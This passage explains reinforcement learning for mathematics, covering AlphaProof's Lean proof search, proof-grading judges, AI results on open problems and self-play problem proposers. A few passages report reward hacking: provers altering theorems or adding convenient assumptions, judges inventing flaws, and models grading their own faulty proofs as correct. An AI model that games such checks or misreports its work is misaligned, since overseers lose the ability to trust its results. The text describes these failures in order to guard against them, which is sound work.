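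Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. The effect of mathematical training on other skills also depended on the starting model. Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

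## Formal mathematics as the closest match to a game

DeepSeek's tree search failed partly because an unfinished argument in English has no well-defined positions to evaluate. A proof written in Lean, a programming language, does have them because a program checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean proofs.

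### A proof as a sequence of moves

To prove a theorem in Lean, a user applies tactics, which are short commands that each change what remains to be proved. At every point, Lean displays the facts available so far and the goals still open. Here is one way to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

1. `intro h` assumes "P and Q" and names this fact *h*. The goal is now "Q and P".
2. `constructor` splits the goal into two, Q and P.
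3. `exact h.2` proves Q from the second half of *h*.
4. `exact h.1` proves P from the first half.

For AlphaProof, the state is Lean's list of facts and open goals, and an action is a tactic, written as text. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. The attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

The return is the sum of the rewards, except that when a proof splits into independent goals, only the longest branch counts. The example uses four tactics, but each branch contains three (`intro`, `constructor` and one `exact`), so the return is −3. The value function therefore estimates how many more tactics the longest remaining branch needs. Hubert and colleagues preferred this to counting every tactic because it encourages AlphaProof to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

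A single tactic can handle a large part of a proof. One problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, takes four numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that (*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) *aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ* < 1.

AlphaProof's proof uses two tactics. One applies a standard inequality between weighted averages, and the other calls a program that proves inequalities automatically and gives it a few algebraic facts as hints. People wrote that program and proved the standard inequality, so AlphaProof's moves rely on a good deal of human mathematics.

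### The network and the search

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters and computes both a policy and a value from the current Lean state. A Go program can list every legal move, but a Lean tactic can be almost any text, so the network generates six at a time. Lean runs them immediately. The search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. If the search visits a state often enough, the network generates more tactics for it.

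The search then chooses among the tactics much as AlphaGo Zero chose moves, by adding an exploration bonus to an estimate of quality. If *V* is the estimated return, the quality score is

*Q* = 0.99^(−*V* − 1)

A tactic that should finish the proof has a *V* of −1 and scores 1. One that starts an 11-tactic route scores 0.90, and one that starts a 51-tactic route scores 0.61.

At an ordinary state, the prover needs only one tactic that works, but after a tactic splits the goal, it must prove every part. Hubert and colleagues call such a split an AND node. At these nodes, the search replaces *Q* with 1 − *Q* to favor the part that looks hardest. If two parts seem to need 3 and 30 tactics, 1 − *Q* is about 0.02 for the easy part and 0.25 for the hard one. Favoring the hard part makes sense because a proof of the easy part is useless if the hard part can't be proved.

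AlphaGo Zero had to commit to a move before its opponent replied. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier state.

When a search succeeds, the network learns to propose the tactics in the finished proof and to predict how many steps remained at each point. Search is thus the policy improvement step, as it was in Go, and a proof provides a training target for every step instead of a single score for the whole answer. But AlphaProof, like STaR, learns nothing from failed attempts, whereas AlphaGo Zero also learned from the losing side's moves.

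### Substitutes for the empty board

Lean meets three of the six conditions that made Go suitable for self-play: its rules are exact, mistakes waste only computing time, and the result is unambiguous. It has no single starting position, no opponent of equal strength, and no useful signal for a beginner who plays at random. DeepMind had to find a substitute for each of these missing conditions.

Random text is almost never a valid tactic, so AlphaProof began with human data. DeepMind pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical writing, repeating the data roughly 50 times. It then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. These steps also made up 10% of the training data throughout the RL stage.

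The starting positions were harder to provide, because proving one theorem doesn't produce the next one to prove. People had written plenty of mathematics problems in ordinary language but very few in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate problems into Lean, a task called auto-formalization. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to get it started. The model then practised on problems with a known correct translation, and AlphaProof tried to prove that the model's translation was equivalent to the known one. When AlphaProof succeeded, DeepMind added the model's translation to the training data.

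The resulting model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them different translations of the same problem. This took about 100,000 TPU-days (days of work by one of Google's AI chips), more than the 80,000 used in the main RL stage, where the system learned to solve the problems.

Many of the translations were wrong. The model correctly translated 60% of 50 representative olympiad problems. These errors did little harm during training, because AlphaProof attempted at random either to prove or to disprove each statement. If omitting the word "positive" makes a translated statement false, finding a counterexample is still useful training, and Lean can check the counterexample.

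In place of an equal opponent, DeepMind used a program called the matchmaker, which chooses problems near AlphaProof's current ability. Hubert and colleagues list a weight of 1 for problems that AlphaProof solves only sometimes, 0.1 for those it keeps failing, and 0.001 for statements it has proved 12 times in a row. The collection of problems was finite, though, and by the end of training AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of it.

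Silver and Sutton's figures for AlphaProof, 100,000 human proofs and 100 million generated ones, leave out other human contributions. AlphaProof found its own solutions, but the problems and the pretraining text came from people. It is therefore a good example of learning from experience, but a weak precedent for Silver's current plan to do without human data.

Lean's reward also covers only part of what mathematicians do. It confirms that a proof is correct, but not that a theorem is interesting or that a new definition is useful. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems rely on a fixed library of concepts, while research also involves building new theories. They call mathematical taste an open research question.

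### Practising for a single problem

During the main RL stage, AlphaProof improved steadily on problems held back from training, and the network learned much of what the search found. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations per problem, a rate earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search.

When AlphaProof can't solve a problem even after a long search, it uses test-time RL, which has no counterpart in AlphaGo Zero. A Gemini model, helped by a simpler program, writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then trains on these variants along with the original. Even if every attempt at the original fails at first, AlphaProof can solve some of the variants and improve until it can solve the original.

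Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on formal-imo, a set of 258 past IMO problems that excludes pure geometry. The bottom two rows of the table give results with test-time RL.

| Computing power per problem | All problems | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
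| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Increasing computation from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a factor of 360, adds 10.5 percentage points. Increasing it to 500 TPU-days, a further factor of 1,000, adds another 14.6 points.

AlphaProof remained weak at combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements, with every amount of compute tested. One likely reason is that combinatorics problems are difficult to express in Lean. The translation model succeeded on 81% of the representative olympiad problems in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, so AlphaProof probably had fewer good combinatorics problems to practice on. Lean's automatic tactics also help more with equations and inequalities than with arguments about arrangements.

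AlphaProof's best-known test was the 2024 IMO. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the contest's hardest, which only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that 58 of the 609 contestants won gold, so the combined system was very good but not superhuman.

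AlphaProof also had advantages that contestants don't have. Each of its three solutions took two to three days of test-time RL, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and failed to translate one of the combinatorics problems on the first day. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. AlphaProof needs a definite statement to work on, so Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers to each of these problems. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% of those to another, but only 7% of those to the hardest.

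### Language models take over much of the search

Within two years, general-purpose language models had learned to write Lean well enough to do much of what AlphaProof did. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind built to attempt open problems. In its most elaborate version, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof with gaps and AlphaProof tries to fill them. Lean can't measure how promising an incomplete proof is, so another Gemini model ranks the drafts and the system continues from the best ones.

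DeepMind ran this system on 353 Lean statements of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the other 344. The nine statements come from seven numbered problems, and two are variants of the catalogued questions. Two others, both parts of one problem that several mathematicians had published work on, had been open for 56 years. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Formal proof systems can therefore find proofs that people had not found, but in May 2026 they still failed on the great majority of the Erdős problems.

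Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler systems on the nine Erdős problems. In the most basic one, Gemini edits a Lean file, reads the error messages and tries again. This system solved all nine problems, while AlphaProof on its own solved none.

The researchers ran only AlphaProof's tree search, without test-time RL, so this was not AlphaProof at its strongest. They had also chosen the nine problems because the full system had solved them, so the comparison can't show what the basic system would have missed among the other 344. On two of the harder problems, the full system was two to five times cheaper. Still, a language model and a proof checker were enough to solve problems that had once seemed to need a specially trained search. RL may have contributed to that result too, since developers use it to train models like Gemini to reason.

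Competition results show the same shift. PutnamBench is a set of Lean problems from the Putnam, the hardest mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. AlphaProof solved 56.1% of the 189 problems in its test, using 500 TPU-days on each. *Numina Fuse* (2026) reports that by September 2026 several provers, including one that used the language model DeepSeek V4, had solved all 672 problems in the full set. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that the company's prover took an average of six hours and about $74 per problem. Provers have also become fast enough to compete live. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official gave the company the problems as each part of the December 2025 Putnam began, and its prover solved all 12, eight of them within the exam time.

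Provers that anyone can download are also strong. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) collects results on miniF2F, an easier set of competition problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 88.1% and BFS-Prover-V2 solves 86.1%, or 95.1% when a Gemini model plans its proofs. Both started from pretrained language models. The paper's own prover, also called NanoProof, is a small public reconstruction of AlphaProof's method. It solves 50.8% with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power.

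Kripner and Straka don't think language models have made tree search obsolete. Nobody has compared a small searching prover with a large language model at equal computing power, and they suggest the best system may combine the two. Search still has practical advantages, such as the ability to divide computation between separate parts of a proof.

Language models are also translating existing research into Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, in about 27,000 lines of code. Lean's public leaderboard collects difficult theorems, most of which have known proofs in ordinary language. Axiom's prover leads it with 264 solutions, including a proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a famous geometry problem that mathematicians settled only in 2025. Translating a known proof into Lean is a different skill from discovering one, but it adds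 to the formal mathematics that was scarce when DeepMind trained AlphaProof.

A language model can also write an argument in ordinary language, which a specialised prover then turns into a Lean proof. In January 2026, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, did this with an argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro for Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem that had no earlier solution in the literature.

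Aristotle can also fix a faulty step in a proof while translating it into Lean. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), mathematicians recall that they found a gap in a ChatGPT proof only after Aristotle had finished the Lean version. They were puzzled, because Lean shouldn't have accepted a proof with a gap. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

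### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can turn a hard problem into an easy one or a true theorem into a false one. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. The original miniF2F contained errors of this kind, including false statements, and Hubert and colleagues had to correct them before using it.

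Sometimes the ambiguity is in the original problem. Two of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved concerned the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several technical meanings. The system first found proofs for one meaning, which showed that the problems should have specified another. It then solved the corrected versions too. The system also settled a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The researchers found a possible counterexample for the complex case numerically, and the system proved that it worked.

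Other problems have to be restated before a prover can attempt them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 open conjectures in Lean, includes the question of how many colours the plane needs so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A prover needs a statement to prove or disprove, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number.

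The software around Lean's core checker can also have faults. Kripner and Straka found that a widely used interface to Lean had accepted invalid proofs, so they rechecked all of NanoProof's proofs as separate files. AlphaProof Nexus has a final check that the system hasn't altered the theorem or added a convenient assumption. These checks guard against reward hacking and are fairly easy to automate. It is harder to automate checking that a formal statement has the intended meaning. For the integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues made the system prove that each Lean definition produced the right first few terms, but people still reviewed the results.

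This review is much less work than checking a whole proof. *LeanMarathon*'s 27,000 lines prove seven target statements, and a reader who trusts Lean needs to examine only those statements and the definitions they use. The review takes more work when a theorem depends on new concepts, since a mistake in any definition can change what the theorem means.

Even a few mis-stated problems can account for a large share of apparent successes, because the mistake often makes a problem easier. Suppose that 18 of 353 open problems are mis-stated, and a prover solves half of those but only 9 of the 335 correct ones. Half of its 18 valid proofs will then prove the wrong theorem. DeepMind's experts therefore compared the Lean statement with the original conjecture each time the system solved an Erdős problem.

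## Competition and research mathematics in ordinary language

AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard in 2024 with Lean checking every step. At the 2025 IMO, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better without a formal checker, writing proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. The IMO's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

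Neither company published its full training method or explained how it turned a written proof into a reward, a step that Lean makes easy. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, credited advances in general-purpose RL and in using more computing power during reasoning. Google DeepMind said it had used new RL techniques with data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and had given its model a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems.

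### How to reward a written proof

The easiest way to grade a model's solution is to check only the final answer. But a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, just as a pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4. Many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often accept invalid proofs when asked to judge them.

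DeepSeek's solution was to train a model to grade whole proofs. The researchers collected 17,503 problems from an olympiad website and had an existing model attempt them. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal error. The researchers then used RL to train the grading model to list a proof's flaws and predict the human grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its predicted grade and the human grade.

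This left a loophole, because a judge could correctly give a bad proof a score of 0 but invent the error. DeepSeek therefore trained a second judge to check whether the flaws the first judge reported were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating. The second judge's average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first judge's grades stayed as accurate as before.

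The model that writes the proofs also has to grade its own work. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the judge easily found errors. If it follows the required format, its reward is

*R* = 0.76 · *s* + 0.24 · (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) · *m*

*s* is the judge's grade for the proof, *s*′ is the grade the model gives itself, and *m* is a rating of the model's self-assessment on the second judge's criteria. The table covers the case where *m* is 1.

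| Judge's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't find a proof therefore earns more by admitting it.

As the model improves, its mistakes become subtler, so the judge needs new graded examples. DeepSeek produced these by running the judge many times on each new proof and having the second judge check any flaws it reported. A proof got full marks if the second judge confirmed none of them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely, and Shao and colleagues found that its grades agreed well with experts' grades.

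Repeating the check helps only with errors the judge sometimes detects. If it detects an error in 10% of checks, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. If it never detects the error, the proof gets full marks and training reinforces the mistake, whereas in Go the rules always score a finished game correctly.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek also used the judge's criteria to guide a search. The model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then selected the best 64 and rewrote them to address the flaws it had found, repeating this until a proof passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds. DeepSeek's earlier tree search had failed partly because its value model had to assess unfinished answers, which are probably harder to judge than complete proofs.

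Human experts judged that DeepSeek's system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. But it could write hundreds of drafts, which contestants can't, and solutions to the Putnam had been online for almost a year, so some may have been in the training data. It still struggled with the hardest olympiad problems. Even so, it reached gold-medal level with a reward from a language model, so reaching that level with RL on proofs doesn't require a formal checker.

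### From exam questions to open problems

Research mathematics is a harder test. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level questions with answers that a program can check. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026. A benchmark with an answer key can't show that a model has surpassed the people who wrote the key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduces a separate set of problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

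Research proofs are also hard to grade. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges this about First Proof, a challenge that asks AI systems for proofs in specialised fields. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the proofs submitted for its second batch of problems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems between them earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems.

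Solutions to well-known open problems came in quick succession. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns points in the plane. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems with no progress on the main question for at least a decade.

In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians wanted to know whether a tiny part of a fluid could begin to flow infinitely fast. OpenAI's proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls this only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

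Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about 100 years of work for one agent. Mathematicians had also done earlier work on the problem. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Their approach built on a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). OpenAI denies using Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work. In November, they announced a stronger result, with no outside force, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

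Teams of that size are not always necessary. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. The company says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing power each, and very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000.

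OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Readers had to find any mistakes in the rest themselves. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Mentions measure fame rather than difficulty, and famous problems have a large literature that a model can draw on. But people have also worked hard on famous problems, so few of the 32 can have been easy questions that nobody had tried.

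The results also suggest that counterexamples, which sometimes require only a search through many cases, are a minority of what AI finds. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. They made up a similar share of OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs for which it equals zero, determine how regularly prime numbers occur. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, where the real part is between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

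In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but, drawing on decades of human research, had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10¹⁶, that is about 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis would reduce it to about 10⁸.

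On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann Hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), and reading one at 50 pages a day would take nearly 14 years.

The proof was so long that a formal checker was essential for convincing other people. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib, which experts had already vetted. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is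 sound. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that all 175,187 modules of the code passed Lean's core checker (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Alpöge describes the work as a collaboration in his announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He directed Claude towards combining two ideas in a simplified setting, then guided it to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a related problem, which relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested the chain's length, and Alpöge says there were tens of such contributions.

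This achievement was therefore less independent than most of OpenAI's October results. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta, whose article Torres summarises, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is nevertheless stronger evidence in one respect. A company that tries 4,000 problems and reports 372 successes may have solved only the ones that happen to be easy for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argues that such selection can't explain the Riemann proof, because people had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035.

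### New concepts or strong problem solving

A proof of an open problem is new by definition, but it may still use familiar ideas. Much of the October work appears to apply known techniques where nobody had thought to use them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick he had used in a few papers, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different field. He found the same trick in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that seemed to him as different as possible.

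The October paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a type of tool for studying primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Another paper addresses whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they couldn't define the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain kind of formula. The model's proof that no such algorithm exists uses a different strategy that doesn't need this definition, but it depends on two other new results that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

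Abreu and colleagues showed on a small scale that a model can combine knowledge no single person has, and these results look like a far more powerful version of that. The Riemann proof may go further, since Alpöge calls one of its two starting ideas "new and shocking", though he doesn't say whether he or Claude had it first. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument also draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

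A good sign of a new concept is that other mathematicians adopt it, but it is too early to look for that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks all 372 results contain clever new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, he predicts that once mathematicians understood these ideas, they could use them to do "all sorts of new things". He expects that distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof will take years.

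### How much of this is due to reinforcement learning

Language models have proved theorems that the best mathematicians could not, the closest result so far to AlphaZero's superhuman play. DeepMind could compare a Go network trained by self-play with one trained on human games, but no public experiment isolates how much RL contributes to the mathematical systems, which also use pretraining on human mathematics, long reasoning and sometimes thousands of agents or an expert's guidance. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

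RL was probably necessary, judging by how much it improved DeepSeek-R1-Zero at contest problems. But it may mainly have taught models to use knowledge they already had from pretraining. To find out, a developer could give a model the same open problems before and after RL, with equal computing power, and use Lean to identify valid proofs. If the model solved nearly as many before RL, that would support the idea that RL mainly taught it to use existing knowledge.

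Long reasoning and teams of agents may also account for much of the success. DeepMind measured how much of AlphaGo Zero's strength depended on search, but nobody has published a similar figure for the mathematical systems.

Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. But mathematics is unusually easy to test, because Lean can confirm a proof at once. An idea for training a better model may need weeks of computation to test, and the result may still be ambiguous.

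## Language models that set their own problems

AlphaGo Zero's games against itself kept producing new positions to practise on, but a language model in RLVR can use up its fixed collection of problems. One remedy is to have a language model write problems as well as solve them. A proposer writes a problem, a solver attempts it, and training rewards the proposer if the problem suits the solver's current ability. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder problems.

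This is self-play only in the looser sense. Liu, Qi and colleagues point out in their conference talk *Position* (2026) that it is not a zero-sum game and has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. They compare it to an automatic curriculum. The difference matters because an opponent in Go can make the game harder only by playing well, while a proposer is rewarded for any problem that satisfies the formula its developers wrote, which may include useless ones.

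### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model play both roles with short Python programs. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program adds the two largest numbers in a list, the input is [3, 9, 4] and the output is 13. The model practises three kinds of task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
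- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that fits. Any list whose two largest numbers add up to 13 is correct.
- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests that program on examples the solver has not seen.

Python also checks every proposed task before the solver attempts it. The program has to run without errors, avoid a list of risky packages, and give the same output when run twice. Since the correct output comes from running the program, nobody has to write an answer key. The researchers gave the model one example to start from, a function that returns its input unchanged.

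If the solver succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

*r* = 1 − *s*, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails

The formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a problem solved once gets a reward of 0.875, and a problem solved four times gets 0.5.

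"Absolute Zero" trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter coding model, on problems the model set itself. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although the problems all involved code. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more, with the combined average rising by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

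The improvement in mathematics looks like the transfer between skills that short timelines depend on. Zhao and colleagues contrast it with models trained by RL on human-written coding problems, which gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. But four of those six models started from a version that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to answer questions, so they had less room to improve. The two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2.

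Some of the gain probably came from abilities that ordinary fine-tuning would also have brought out. Absolute Zero training raised the general Qwen2.5-7B base model to about 38.4% on the same mathematics tests, and Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of that model scores 37.0%. Reaching 38.4% without any human-written problems is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model gained abilities it couldn't have learned from human data.

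### R-Zero and majority voting

Absolute Zero needs a program that can work out the right answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without one. Their proposer writes mathematics problems in ordinary language, and the solver answers each problem ten times. The most common answer then serves as the answer key. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer earns

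*r* = 1 − 2 · |*p* − ½|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. Before the penalty, a question on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1, one with eight in agreement earns 0.4, and one with all ten earns nothing. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven answers agreed.

After three rounds, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 42.6% to 49.1%. Training on questions from an untrained proposer raised it to 45.0%, so more than a third of the gain didn't require training the proposer. The model also improved on general reasoning tests, from 26.3% to 31.2%. When the researchers trained the solver on all the questions, including those with very low or very high agreement, it scored 26.7% on these tests, almost the same as before training.

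As with the chess models that imitated weak players, a majority vote can't correct a mistake that the solver usually makes. Training then rewards the mistake and makes it more common.

The gains did not last. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse after the first round, and the 4-billion-parameter model after the third. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) continued an R-Zero run for 15 rounds. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems that the model could solve at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so with continued training the model lost solutions it could previously find.

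One reason a model may stop improving on questions it sets itself is that they become less varied than they look. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's proposer, the model that writes the questions, got better at avoiding repeated wording while its questions increasingly required the same reasoning. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits can become one about cars and wheels without changing the calculation. The proposer could also return to old questions, because the penalty for repetition covered only the current batch. Li and colleagues translated each question into a short program, compared the programs, and kept a memory of earlier questions. With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6%.

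In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) divided mathematics into 128 regions and gave the proposer extra reward for questions from neglected ones. This beat R-Zero by about four points on one set of competition problems. But Mishra derived these regions from about 12,500 problems in an existing dataset, so the method still relies on outside data to define what mathematics includes.

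### Convoluted problems that earn a high reward

A set of problems can be varied without being useful. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a proposer and a solver for about 200 rounds, much longer than in earlier studies, on a fixed set of 3,323 Lean theorems. Both models started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter prover. In each round, the solver attempted every theorem eight times. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one, which the solver also attempted eight times. Lean checked all the proofs.

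The proposer's reward is the product of two numbers. One is 1 − *s*, as in Absolute Zero, except that it is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The other is a quality score from a third copy of the model, the guide. The guide gives up to five points for relevance to the unsolved theorem, up to two for a simple conclusion, and one for having no unnecessary assumptions. A very complicated conclusion reduces the quality score to zero.

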